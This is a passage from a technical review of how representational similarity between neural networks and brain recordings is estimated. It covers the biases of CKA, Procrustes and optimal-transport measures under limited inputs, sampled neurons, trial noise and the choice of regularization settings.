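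*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that ordinary CKA also went up after adding random noise to representations averaged over tokens, or after shuffling a Gram matrix to destroy its meaning. Noise that is equally strong in all directions increases the effective number of dimensions, which raises the chance baseline. The paper uses debiased CKA for its main results and finds the same main trends with mKNN.

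Debiasing made a smaller difference for Tang and colleagues, who study how to tell whether one language model derives from another. In an existing method called REEF, a high CKA on 200 questions counts as evidence of a common origin, and a score below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated. Tang and colleagues applied REEF to the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. Debiasing lowered the average score from 0.718 to 0.646 for unrelated pairs and from 0.843 to 0.801 for related pairs. The gap widened slightly, but the two groups still overlapped. After debiasing, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B still scored higher with an unrelated model (0.685) than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

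A baseline calculated from the width of these models would have suggested a much larger correction. Most of their similarity is therefore not an effect of having only 200 inputs. When Tang and colleagues gave the seven models random weights, the average debiased CKA between them fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Debiasing makes the expected score zero for statistically unrelated data, but untrained networks still score above zero because they preserve some of the similarities between their inputs. Tang and colleagues attribute the rest of the similarity to training on similar data and tasks, although a few dominant directions could also contribute.

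With enough inputs, debiasing may change almost nothing. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) compared two sizes of the language model Pythia on 16,000 tokens and obtained 0.898 for corresponding layers both with and without debiasing. For comparisons with an untrained copy of the smaller model, the two estimators gave 0.059 and 0.057. This difference of 0.002 is far below the 0.08 that the formula gives for Gaussian data of the same widths. That again suggests that these representations have a low effective dimension.

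### The costs and limits of debiasing

The CKA of a full population of inputs is never negative, so a slightly negative debiased score usually means that the true value is near zero and the estimate fell below it by chance. Replacing negative scores with zero brings back an upward bias in averages over many pairs of networks.

Debiasing also makes the scores noisier. Xiong and colleagues note that reducing bias often increases variance. For unrelated Gaussian data, debiased CKA has a standard deviation of about 1.4/n. With 1,000 inputs that is 0.0014, about twice that of ordinary CKA when the networks also have 1,000 neurons each, because removing the diagonal shrinks the denominator but leaves the random variation in the numerator almost unchanged. With 20 inputs the standard deviation is about 0.07, so a debiased score of 0.1 is weak evidence of similarity. In *Network of Theseus*, the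 unbiased estimator gave results similar to or worse than those of ordinary CKA outside the GPT-2 experiment, though the paper does not establish that noise was the cause.

Some bias remains after debiasing, and an example from Xiong and colleagues shows why no estimator can remove all of it. Suppose all neurons in one network respond identically, and each neuron in the other responds the same way with probability p and in an unrelated way otherwise. The true CKA is p/√(p² + (1 − p)²). If an experimenter records a fixed number of neurons, the number that match follows a binomial distribution, so the average of any estimator is a polynomial in p. The true CKA is not a polynomial, so no estimator's average can equal it over a whole range of p. By the same argument, the squared Procrustes distance has no unbiased estimator.

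Debiasing assumes that the inputs are independent, because it removes only the comparison of each row with itself. Suppose an analyst collects 1,000 rows by showing each of 500 images twice to two unrelated networks with 1,000 neurons each. The comparisons between an image's two copies remain, so debiased CKA is about 0.50, the same as ordinary CKA for 1,000 different images. Neighbouring video frames or tokens from one text can cause a milder version of this problem. *MiniWAM* (2026), a study of models that predict the effects of a robot's actions, uses debiased CKA because its representations have more dimensions than it has paired samples. It keeps rows from the same demonstration together when resampling to estimate uncertainty, and compares its scores with those of randomly initialized models.

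Shuffling the inputs is another way to correct for chance, and Gröger and colleagues found that its results agree closely with those of debiased CKA. Neither correction accounts for neurons that weren't recorded. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), the denominator of debiased CKA stays biased when an experiment records only a few neurons from a larger population.

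## Sampling only some of the neurons

Brain recordings capture a small fraction of the neurons in a region, so the columns of a representation matrix, like the rows, are often a sample. One widely used macaque dataset has about a thousand electrodes per animal, divided among three visual areas. Neuroscientists usually want to know how similar the whole populations are. CKA computed from a few recorded neurons tends to understate this similarity, and showing the animal more images does not correct this.

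### Why fewer neurons lower CKA

Debiased CKA leaves out the comparison of each input with itself, but its denominator still compares each neuron with itself. Dividing each Gram matrix by its number of neurons leaves CKA unchanged. With this scaling and many inputs, HSIC(K, L) is the average squared covariance between a neuron of X and a neuron of Y, which are always different neurons. HSIC(K, K), in the denominator, averages over all d² pairs of X's d neurons, including the d pairs that match a neuron with itself.

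Suppose every neuron has variance 1. A neuron's squared covariance with itself is 1, while the average for two different neurons is 1/PR, where PR is the participation ratio of the full population. The average over all pairs is therefore

HSIC(K, K) = 1/d + (1 − 1/d)/PR = (1/PR) · (1 + (PR − 1)/d)

when it should be 1/PR. Chanwoo Chun and coworkers, in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, derive the resulting score:

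debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √[ (1 + (PR₁ − 1)/d₁) · (1 + (PR₂ − 1)/d₂) ]

The number of inputs does not appear. For two separate samples of neurons from the same population, the true CKA is 1, but the formula gives these scores:

| Neurons in each sample | PR = 10 | PR = 100 | PR = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Murphy and colleagues' test with random numbers could not reveal this bias, because the true CKA there was zero, and zero divided by any factor is still zero.

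If an analyst compares several complete networks with one recording, the recording's factor is the same for all of them, so on average their order doesn't change. But the factor can differ between regions, so the order of regions can change. Suppose a complete network has a true CKA of 0.4 with region A and 0.5 with region B, and an experimenter records 100 neurons in each region. If the participation ratio is 10 in A and 200 in B, debiased CKA gives 0.38 for A and 0.29 for B, which reverses their order.

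Using a second animal as a benchmark causes another problem, because comparing two animals involves two incomplete recordings, while comparing a model with an animal involves only one. Suppose the true similarity is 0.3 in both comparisons, each recording has 100 neurons, and the participation ratio is 301. The model then scores 0.15 and the second animal 0.075, so the model looks twice as similar to the first animal's brain as the second animal's brain does.

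### Leaving out same-neuron pairs

Chun and colleagues correct the denominator by removing the pairs in which a neuron meets itself. With K = XXᵀ/d, and xₐ for the responses of neuron a, the corrected term is

[ d² · HSIC(K, K) − Σ HSIC(xₐxₐᵀ, xₐxₐᵀ) ] / (d(d − 1))

where the sum runs over the neurons and every HSIC is the unbiased estimate. The numerator needs no change unless both matrices contain the same neurons, as when an analyst compares two trials of one recording. The corrected score is still a ratio, so some bias remains. It can also exceed 1. An estimator that averages about 1 for identical populations has to overshoot some of the time.

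In a simulation with 300-dimensional inputs and a true CKA of 1, debiased CKA followed the formula, which gives 0.40 for 200 neurons in each sample. The corrected score stayed close to 1. The researchers then split the electrodes in each area of a monkey's visual cortex into separate sets and compared the sets. Since the sets sample the same area, the score should be about 1. The corrected score was close to 1 even with few electrodes, while ordinary and debiased CKA were well below 1 and depended on the number of electrodes.

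Between the two monkeys, the corrected score was about 0.6 for V1, an early visual area, 0.45 for the intermediate area V4, and 0.3 for the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which responds to objects. The researchers also compared these areas with two image networks. With every estimator, V1 best matched early layers and IT best matched late layers, so that conclusion did not depend on the correction. The networks' best match was weaker for IT than for V1, but the similarity between the monkeys was also lower in IT by a similar factor. Relative to the similarity between monkeys, the networks were about equally close to all three areas. The uncorrected scores for V4 and IT rose as the researchers added electrodes and had not leveled off when they had used all of them.

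The correction changed the conclusion of another analysis, which tested whether an area represents two categories of object differently by comparing its responses to images from each. This comparison treats neurons as the inputs and images as the neurons, so having few images per category lowers the score. Debiased CKA was low in V1, which would suggest that this early area already separates the categories. But the corrected score was near 1 for every pair of categories, which suggests that it does not.

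The correction, which leaves out same-neuron pairs, assumes that the recorded neurons are a random sample of the population. Electrodes in a fixed array sit close together and record neurons that respond to a limited part of the visual field. Two animals may therefore differ partly because their arrays cover different parts, and the correction cannot remove that difference.

### How many components a recording can resolve

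Kang and colleagues study how recording only some of the neurons affects individual principal components. They keep the inputs fixed and treat each recorded neuron as a random mixture of the population. With few neurons, the pattern of a weak component in the recording spreads over many patterns in the population instead of matching one, which they call delocalization.

A classic result in random matrix theory shows that a component's pattern can be lost abruptly as fewer neurons are recorded. If one component has variance λ and all the others have variance 1, its recorded pattern substantially matches the true one only when λ exceeds 1 + √(n/d), where n is the number of inputs and d is the number of neurons. Below this threshold, the two patterns are nearly unrelated. For 200 inputs and 30 neurons, the threshold is about 3.6.

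In neural data, the variances usually fall off gradually, often roughly as a power law. Kang and colleagues calculated which components remain recognizable when the i-th variance is i^(−1.2). Adding neurons made more components recognizable, but adding inputs made little difference to the leading ones. A standard approximation gives a sense of the numbers. The share of a pattern that leaks into its neighbour is about

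λᵢλᵢ₊₁ / ( d · (λᵢ − λᵢ₊₁)² )

With 30 neurons, this is 5% between components 1 and 2, 14% between 2 and 3, and 69% between 5 and 6, where the approximation is breaking down. With 300 neurons, it is 7% between 5 and 6. The number of components a recording can resolve therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of neurons.

Sampling only some of the neurons can reverse a ranking based on SVCCA. Kang and colleagues simulated a brain and two models. Model 1 shared mainly the brain's first three components, and Model 2 mainly the next three. Model 2 was the closer match when all the neurons were included, but Model 1 scored higher with 200 inputs and only 30 neurons, because sampling weakens the match more for later components. Linear CKA is protected from this kind of reversal on average because sampling scales both models' scores by a common factor. SVCCA has no such common factor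 because it weights all retained components equally, even those the recording resolves poorly.

To estimate the population's similarity, the method fits a power law to the recorded variances and calculates how much each pattern should have spread. It then searches for the population matches that best reproduce the recorded ones. In simulations with a true similarity of 1, it gave values near 1 from about 20 neurons. Applied to 20 of the 103 neurons recorded in visual area V2, it raised the similarity of every model tested. This is weaker evidence, because the true values are unknown and a correction for underestimation would be expected to raise scores. The method also depends on the power law fitting well and on trial averaging having removed most of the noise.

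### Estimating Procrustes distance from few inputs

Williams and colleagues had already named the number of inputs and neurons needed for an accurate distance as an important open issue. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, took up the part about inputs for Procrustes distance. They work with the similarity

(s₁ + s₂ + …) / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖)

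where the sᵢ are the singular values of XᵀY. The usual "plug-in" estimate applies this formula directly to the sampled inputs. It is too high when the true similarity is low, because the best rotation also fits chance agreements in the sample.

Procrustes similarity needs more inputs than CKA to bring its chance baseline down. For two unrelated Gaussian representations with d neurons each and n inputs, where n is much larger than d, the plug-in Procrustes similarity is about 0.85√(d/n). With 100 neurons, that is 0.27 for 1,000 inputs and 0.085 for 10,000, while ordinary linear CKA gives about 0.09 and 0.01. More generally, Pospisil and colleagues prove that halving the worst-case error takes four times as many inputs. If the number of neurons doubles, keeping the error the same takes between two and four times as many inputs.

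Their alternative starts from quantities that they can estimate without bias. Write λᵢ for the square of the i-th singular value of the true covariance between the two networks. The sums Σλᵢ, Σλᵢ² and so on have unbiased estimates, but the similarity needs Σ√λᵢ. They therefore approximate the square root by a polynomial:

√λ ≈ c₀ + c₁λ + c₂λ² + …

and combine the estimated sums with the same coefficients. No polynomial matches the square root exactly, because its slope is infinite at zero. Adding higher powers improves the match, but estimates of those sums are noisier. The analyst sets a limit on the bias, and the method chooses the coefficients that minimize the worst-case error within it. A strict limit gives an estimate that is right on average but varies a lot between samples, while a loose one gives a steadier estimate that may be consistently wrong.

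This limit is another setting that can change the reported similarity, although the method provides a confidence interval that accounts for the possible bias. In simulations, the 95% intervals missed the true value 2.3% of the time.

The researchers then tested both estimates on recordings from mouse visual cortex, using groups of 40 neurons and 400 images. To create a case with a true similarity of 0, they paired different neurons that had responded to different images. The moment-based estimate was about right, and the plug-in estimate was too high. For a true similarity of 1, they compared the same neurons on two presentations of the same images. In this case the plug-in estimate did better. The moment-based estimate was too low, and its interval covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

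When different groups of neurons were compared on the same images, the moment-based estimate was near 0.5, but it was almost completely uncertain with 400 images. With all 2,800 images, the interval narrowed to about 0.25 to 0.75. This range applies to groups of 40 neurons. Larger samples from the same region might differ less, because the method corrects for missing inputs but not for missing neurons.

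### A distance with an unbiased estimator

Since neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, Xiong and colleagues turn to a distance that has no ratio or square root:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 · HSIC(K, L)

CKD stands for centered kernel distance. Each Gram matrix is again divided by its number of neurons. The corrected estimates of the three terms are unbiased, so their sum is too. Harvey and colleagues had already studied the same quantity under another name, as the average distance between readouts.

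Xiong and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate is at most

C · (CKD² · ε + ε²), with ε = 1/n + 1/d₁ + 1/d₂

where C depends on how large the neurons' responses can get. The number of dimensions of the input space does not enter the rate. By contrast, estimating how one neuron responds across a high-dimensional set of images can take a number of images that grows exponentially with the dimension. The bound also tightens as the two representations become more alike.

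The bound describes how the error shrinks, but it is of little use for choosing a sample size because C includes a factor of 65,536 that the researchers did not try to reduce. It also limits only the absolute error, which can be large relative to CKD² because CKD² tends to be small for high-dimensional representations. If all neurons have variance 1, the squared distance between two unrelated representations is 1/PR₁ + 1/PR₂. In simulations with random networks and 1,000 input dimensions, the variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/(nd), faster than the bound guarantees.

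In trained image networks, the variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/n + 1/d, as the bound predicts, whether the test images resembled the training images or showed objects on a white background. It fell the same way in V1, V4 and IT in two macaques. Increasing only the number of images or only the number of neurons eventually stopped helping, so Xiong and colleagues recommend keeping the two numbers about equal, allowing for the resources each requires. For example, with 22,000 images and 100 neurons in each system, doubling the number of neurons halves ε, while doubling the number of images barely changes it.

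They also ranked the distances among ten systems (four networks and six monkey recordings) and checked how well small samples reproduced the order. Samples with similar numbers of images and neurons did about as well as, or better than, samples with ten times as many of just one of the two. CKD recovered the order more reliably than CKA, especially from small samples. The researchers suggest that CKA needs more data because it also requires estimating the overall scale of each representation.

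Because CKD is sensitive to scale, a network can be farther from a rescaled copy of itself than from an unrelated network. If Y is a copy of X with all responses doubled, its Gram matrix is four times as large, so CKD² between them is 9‖K‖², where K is X's centered Gram matrix and ‖K‖² is in HSIC's units. For an unrelated network with the same norm as X, CKD² from X is only 2‖K‖². Electrode voltages and network activations have no common unit, so researchers have to choose a scale before comparing them. Normalizing both Gram matrices to length 1 removes this choice, but the squared distance then equals 2 − 2 · CKA, which again cannot be estimated without bias.

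Xiong and colleagues recommend estimating the uncertainty of CKD² with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed inputs and neurons with replacement. The bootstrap becomes unreliable when the true distance is at or near zero. The main source of variation shrinks with CKD² and vanishes at zero, leaving smaller fluctuations that the ordinary bootstrap does not reproduce properly. Testing whether the distance is zero therefore requires another method, such as a permutation test.

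### Trial-to-trial noise

A neuron's response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next. If this noise is independent across neurons, leaving out same-neuron pairs also removes the bias it causes in CKD², even with one presentation per image. Neurons in the same brain often fluctuate together, however, for example when the animal becomes more alert. Suppose two neurons have covariance c across images and their noise has covariance v within a trial. If the analyst averages the responses over L presentations, the estimate of c² comes out on average as

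(c + v/L)²

With c = v = 0.1, the estimate is 0.04 for one presentation and 0.0225 for two, while the true value is 0.01. Recording more images or more neurons does not reduce this bias. It can make two systems look too different, or too similar if they share noise from being recorded at the same time.

Two presentations of each stimulus are enough to remove the bias caused by trial noise. Xiong and colleagues multiply one neuron's responses from the first presentation by the other neuron's from the second, so no product contains noise from the same trial twice. They then swap the presentations and average the results. When systems are recorded separately, only the comparisons within each system need this step.

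Pospisil and colleagues similarly use repeated presentations to estimate the variances in the denominator of Procrustes similarity. The correction can be large. If the noise variance is ten times the signal variance in both systems, dividing by the total variance lowers a perfect similarity from 1 to 1/11.

Correlated noise may also affect the monkey results of Chun and colleagues, who did not split trials. Two sets of electrodes in the same animal share noise from the same trials. This noise raises both the numerator and the denominator of CKA, so the score can still be close to 1. Two animals do not share that noise, so it raises only the denominator and lowers the score. Noise could therefore explain part of the fall in similarity between animals from V1 to IT, particularly since responses in IT varied more from trial to trial.

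The macaque dataset has 22,248 images that each animal saw only once and another 100 that it saw 30 times. Showing every image twice in the same recording time would halve the number of different images. It would also change ε very little, because with only a few hundred electrodes per area, nearly all of ε already comes from sampling only some of the neurons.

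## Regularized optimal transport

Soft matching distance uses optimal transport to pair the individual neurons of two networks. The result depends on how much the setting ε blurs the pairing and on whether every neuron must have a partner.

### Cost table, transport plan and equal mass

Soft matching finds the transport plan P with the lowest total cost ΣPᵢⱼCᵢⱼ, where Cᵢⱼ is the squared distance ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² between neurons xᵢ and yⱼ. The equal-mass constraint requires each xᵢ to send out its full share of mass, 1/d, and each yⱼ to receive its full share, 1/d′.

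Khosla and Williams explain why the best plan is one-to-one when d = d′, even though splitting is allowed. The total cost is linear in the entries of P, so it reaches its minimum at a corner of the set of allowed plans. By a classic theorem, the corners are exactly the one-to-one pairings.

The constraint also stops a wide network from scoring as a perfect match to narrower networks that are unlike each other. Khosla and Williams contrast soft matching with semi-matching, which pairs each neuron with its most similar partner, even if other neurons share that partner. In their example, X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, while Z contains all six. Semi-matching gives both X and Y a similarity of 1 with Z, although X and Y have a similarity of 0 with each other. Soft matching gives each of them 0.5 with Z, because half of Z's neurons have no counterpart.

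As a side effect, duplicating a neuron can change the distance. Suppose X has neurons a and b, and Y has two copies of a and one of b. Response a holds half the mass in X but two thirds in Y, so a sixth of the total mass must move from b to a. The squared soft matching distance is therefore a sixth of the squared distance between a and b, even though every neuron has an exact counterpart in the other network.

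Khosla and Williams used the measure to test whether networks trained separately end up with similar single neurons. They gradually rotated one network's representation from its own axes towards random ones. The average correlation between matched neurons fell steadily, whether the networks differed in starting weights, design or training data. CKA would have stayed constant. Khosla and Williams computed the exact plan without regularization, as did *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025).

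### What ε does to the plan

Entropic regularization adds a penalty for concentrating mass on a few pairs:

minimize Σ PᵢⱼCᵢⱼ + ε Σ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

The solution always has the form

Pᵢⱼ = aᵢ · exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) · bⱼ

and the Sinkhorn algorithm finds the factors aᵢ and bⱼ. It starts from the table exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) and rescales each row to sum to 1/d. It then rescales each column to sum to 1/d′, which slightly disturbs the rows, and repeats both steps until the rows and columns are all correct.

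When ε is small, a pair with even a moderately higher cost gets almost no mass, and the plan is close to the exact one. When ε is very large, exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) is near 1 for every pair, so each neuron spreads its mass evenly over the whole other network. As *Entropic Regularization of the Nested Distance* (2021) notes, the regularized plan still satisfies the equal-mass constraint, so it costs at least as much as the exact plan. Its cost approaches the exact cost as ε goes to 0.

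Analysts accept this blurring mainly for speed. An exact solver's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, while the Sinkhorn algorithm runs well on parallel hardware. Regularization also makes the solution unique, according to *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), and less sensitive to small changes in the data, according to *Unbalanced Optimal Transport, from Theory to Numerics* (2022).

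Like the ridge parameter κ, ε has units. Multiplying all responses by 10 makes the costs 100 times larger, so the same ε blurs the plan much less. Adding inputs also raises the costs, unless the analyst rescales each neuron's responses to unit length.

### A copy that scores worse than a degraded network

Suppose a network has two neurons whose responses are a squared distance of 1 apart. In an exact copy of it, the two correct pairs cost 0 and the two wrong pairs cost 1. The Sinkhorn weights are 1 for a correct pair and e^(−1/ε) for a wrong one, so the transport cost, which is the share of mass on wrong pairs, is

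e^(−1/ε) / (1 + e^(−1/ε)) = 1/(1 + e^(1/ε))

This is near 0 for small ε and approaches 0.5 as ε grows. Now suppose a degraded network has two neurons that respond identically, at the midpoint between the two original responses. Every pair has a distance of 0.5 and a cost of 0.25, so the total is 0.25 at every ε. The copy's total is higher than that when e^(1/ε) is below 3, or equivalently when ε is above 1/ln 3, about 0.91. Above this value, the degraded network counts as closer to the original than the exact copy does.

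The threshold is lower if the software reports the transport cost plus the penalty. *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms* (Houry, Feydy and Vialard, 2026) defines the penalty as ε times the divergence of the plan from a fully spread one. The plan stays the same, but the copy's score becomes ε · ln(2/(1 + e^(−1/ε))), which passes 0.25 at ε of about 0.41. At ε = 0.6, the copy therefore scores better than the degraded network if the software reports the transport cost alone, but worse if it reports the total.

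A standard correction is the Sinkhorn divergence, which subtracts what each network scores against itself:

S(X, Y) = OT(X, Y) − ½ OT(X, X) − ½ OT(Y, Y)

where OT is the total including the penalty. For an exact copy all three terms are equal, so the result is 0 at every ε.

| ε | Transport cost, copy | Transport cost, degraded | Sinkhorn divergence, copy | Sinkhorn divergence, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
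| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.006 |
| → ∞ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The correction restores the order, but the degraded network's score also shrinks to 0 as ε grows. With squared distances as costs, the Sinkhorn divergence approaches the squared distance between the two networks' average neurons. These averages coincide in this example, so the divergence barely distinguishes the networks when ε is large.

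The uncorrected cost is also biased against wide networks, because each neuron has more wrong partners to be matched with. Suppose all neurons in a network are uncorrelated with one another and have centered responses of unit length, so the squared distance between any two is 2. If the network has 10 neurons and is compared with an exact copy of itself at ε = 0.29, the transport plan assigns about 1% of the mass to wrong partners. With 1,000 neurons, it assigns about half.

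This arithmetic proves that ε can reverse a ranking, but not that it has reversed a published one. Khosla and Williams left entropic versions of their distance to future work, and there appears to be no published study that ranks networks by soft matching at several values of ε. The closest study, *Two-Sample Homogeneity Test via Entropic Optimal Transport* (2026), used ordinary statistical samples. It found that a very small ε distorted the test's error rate and made the computation unstable, while moderate values tied to the scale of the data worked well. With an extremely large ε, the test still detected differences in the mean, as expected from the limit of the Sinkhorn divergence, but the paper warns against preferring large values for this reason.

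### Leaving some neurons unmatched

In *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) use simulations to directly test relaxing the equal-mass constraint. They let each neuron give or receive less than its full share and fix only the total matched mass s, between 0 and 1. The plan can then leave out neurons that are mostly noise or have no counterpart.

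They compared two models with a reference network of 100 neurons. Model A contained counterparts of all 100, plus 60 neurons of pure noise. Model B had 100 neurons, of which 80 matched the reference. Full soft matching gave A a correlation of 0.339 and B 0.415, so it ranked B higher. Partial matching gave A 0.715 and B 0.645, which reversed the order.

Kapoor and colleagues call A the correct answer because it shares more neurons with the reference. That is reasonable if A's extra 60 neurons are recording artefacts. But if they were real features that the reference lacks, preferring B would be defensible, because 37.5% of A would have no counterpart, compared with 20% of B. The score therefore measures how much of both networks matches under the equal-mass constraint, and how good the best matches are under partial matching.

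The result also depends on how the analyst chooses s. Kapoor and colleagues plot the transport cost against the unmatched share and pick the point where the curve bends most sharply. In another simulation, networks of 120 and 190 neurons had 100 neurons in common, so 100/190 of the mass, or 0.53, could be matched correctly. The rule gave s = 0.47, which excluded the noise but also about a tenth of the signal. The reported score averages over the matched neurons only, and lowering s can never reduce it because the worst matches are dropped first. Two networks with a single neuron in common could score 1 at a small enough s. A partial matching score therefore means little without its value of s, and a ranking may compare scores computed at different values, since s is chosen separately for each comparison. Partial matching also does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

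On brain scans, the method did tend to remove the right voxels. Kapoor and colleagues matched voxels between two people who had viewed the same photographs, in six early visual areas. As s fell, the remaining voxels were on average more reliable across repeated viewings, even though the method did not use reliability scores. Removing voxels in the method's order also gave nearly the same results as a much slower procedure that removes each voxel in turn and recomputes the match.

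### Transport between layers

Most comparisons of whole networks match each layer to its best partner independently, so several layers may share one partner while others have none. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, apply the equal-mass idea to layers too. They compute a soft matching cost for every pair of layers, then use these costs to find a second transport plan that spreads each layer of one network over the layers of the other. Neither step has an entropic term.

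They tested the plans by using one network to reconstruct the other's responses to held-out inputs. For six pairs of language models, the correlation ranged from 0.383 to 0.558, compared with 0.346 to 0.524 when each layer was matched only with its best partner. The plans also paired early layers with early layers and late layers with late layers more clearly than independent matching did.

Part of the improvement in reconstruction seems to come from averaging over several layers, even if they are the wrong ones. In a control, Shah and Khosla shuffled which layers the plan combined but kept the neuron matching within each pair of layers. This control still beat independent matching for four of the six pairs, and the full method beat the control by only 0.009 to 0.048. In brain data from four people, shuffling the regions lowered the correlation sharply, for example from 0.244 to 0.135. The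 full method reconstructed brain responses no better than independent matching did, but it more consistently paired each visual region with the same region in the other person.

Requiring every layer to be matched can also lower the score. For two sizes of the vision model ViT-MAE, the multi-level plan scored 0.149, while independent matching scored 0.417. Allowing a rotation within each pair of layers raised these scores to 0.788 and 0.571, putting the multi-level plan ahead. Shah and Khosla did not test a version that leaves some layers unmatched. Run time also limits the method, because it solves a transport problem for every pair of layers.

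### Matching inputs without labels

Soft matching knows which input is which and has to find the matching neurons. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment drops the neurons and hides the labels of the inputs. It takes a table of distances between inputs from each system, D and D′, and looks for the plan P between the two sets of inputs that minimizes

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Pᵢₖ Pⱼₗ

over all i, j, k and l. If the plan sends input i to k and input j to l, the distance between i and j should equal the distance between k and l. The analyst then uses the labels to check the result. The matching rate is the share of inputs that the plan sends mainly to themselves.

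The plan appears twice in each term, so the problem is no longer linear and can have many local minima. Suppose both systems place three inputs a, b and c at equal intervals on a line. Matching each input to itself gives a distortion of 0, but so does swapping a and c. An equal mixture of the two plans has a higher distortion than either, because it sends a partly to each end of the line. A search that improves the plan in small steps can therefore get stuck near the swapped plan, even if small irregularities in real data make the correct one slightly better. Ordinary transport doesn't have this problem, because any mixture of two optimal plans is also optimal.

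Houry and colleagues counted the minima for a match between two poses of a three-dimensional human figure. From 500 random starting points, their solver reached 25 distinct minima, most of them with body parts swapped. The best eight minima accounted for 82% of the runs, and more runs ended at the correct match than at any other minimum. Distances between neural responses may be less symmetric than a human body, so these numbers do not carry over directly, but one run is not enough.

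Adding an entropic term makes the transport plan easier to find but blurs it. Subtracting self-costs is less effective here than in ordinary transport. Houry and colleagues show that, at large ε, the corrected distance can be 0 for two sets of points with different shapes.

### How the search affects the findings

Researchers usually try many values of ε, each from a new random start, and keep the plan with the lowest distortion. They exclude the entropic term from this comparison because its size depends on ε. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023) used this method, with 500 values of ε from 0.0001 to 0.1, to compare people's judgments of how similar 93 colours are with the judgments of two language models and with distances in two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB.

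| Compared with people with typical colour vision | RSA correlation | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Random matching would get 1.1% of the colours right. GPT-4's lead is too large to be chance, but the difference between GPT-3.5 and LAB is only eleven correct colours against four, each count taken from one selected plan.

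Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, compared 27 image networks with human similarity judgments of 1,854 objects. For each network, they tried 500 values of ε from 0.0001 to 0.001 and reported both the plan with the lowest distortion and the plan with the highest matching rate. In the lowest-distortion plans, a few networks trained on images with captions matched about 20% of the objects, some trained with class labels matched about 10%, and most of the others were near chance. In the plans with the highest matching rate, most networks trained with captions or labels matched about 10% or more. Networks trained on images alone did poorly in both.

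The finding that captions or labels help therefore holds under both rules, but the number of networks that appear to match people depends on the rule. Takahashi and colleagues report results under the second rule because the matching rate can jump between plans with similar distortion. But that rule uses the labels to choose the plan, so its results show that the search passed through a partly correct plan, not that the distances alone identify it.

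Picking the best of many plans also raises the chance baseline. The best of 500 random one-to-one assignments matches about five inputs correctly, regardless of how many there are. Takahashi and colleagues simulate this selection to account for it. They describe the networks trained on images alone as at chance, but the best of these networks correctly matched 27 objects (1.46%), which is low but well above five.

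Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025), in *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, measured a baseline by shuffling human ratings of 550 videos. The shuffled ratings matched 1.0% to 1.2% of videos correctly, or about six, whereas a single random assignment would match one on average. In subsets of 100 and 250 videos, the baseline was again about five or six videos, which is what selecting the best of several hundred plans would produce. The 2.36% match between people and the model Gemini is therefore about twice chance, rather than the thirteen times implied by comparison with a single random assignment. Gemini did much better at matching videos to the right category, at 50.5% compared with 17% to 19% for shuffled ratings.

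A low matching rate can mean that the two systems differ or that the search failed. Calculating the distortion of the correct matching can help distinguish these cases, and it takes a single evaluation once the labels are known. If this distortion is lower than that of the matching the search selected, the search missed a better plan. If it is higher, a wrong matching fits the distances better than the correct one does, and trying more values of ε will not help.

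## Which inputs are compared and how they are grouped

The analyst chooses the rows of the representation matrix before applying any measure. This choice is not a parameter in any formula, but it can reverse a ranking just as κ or σ can. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) separates two decisions: which inputs to admit, for example by discarding short recordings, and whether to group them, for example by averaging all photographs of dogs into one row. Invariance to rotation or scaling concerns the columns of the finished matrix, so a different choice of rows can still change the result.

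### Broad and narrow image sets

Suppose network X has one component of variance 10 that separates animals from vehicles, and 20 components of variance 1 that vary within each category. Y has the same category component, but its 20 weak components are unrelated to those of X. Z shares all 20 weak components with X but doesn't separate animals from vehicles at all. With many images, linear CKA gives these scores:

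| Images | Y against X | Z against X |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Animals only | 0 | 1 |

When all the images show animals, the category component is constant, so centering removes it. The ranking reverses even though the networks and the measure are the same.

*Dogs aren’t Cars*, a contribution to the Re-Align workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, argues that CKA has this problem in practice. If the images span many categories, the score mostly reflects agreement on the categories, which any competent classifier would show. The work draws on two winning entries to a challenge organized by the workshop. One track asked for 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models disagree as much as possible. The winning entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, searched 6,250 photographs of 118 dog breeds and seven wild relatives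 for the 1,000 that gave the lowest CKA among 25 of the models. Across all the models, these images had an average CKA of 0.45.

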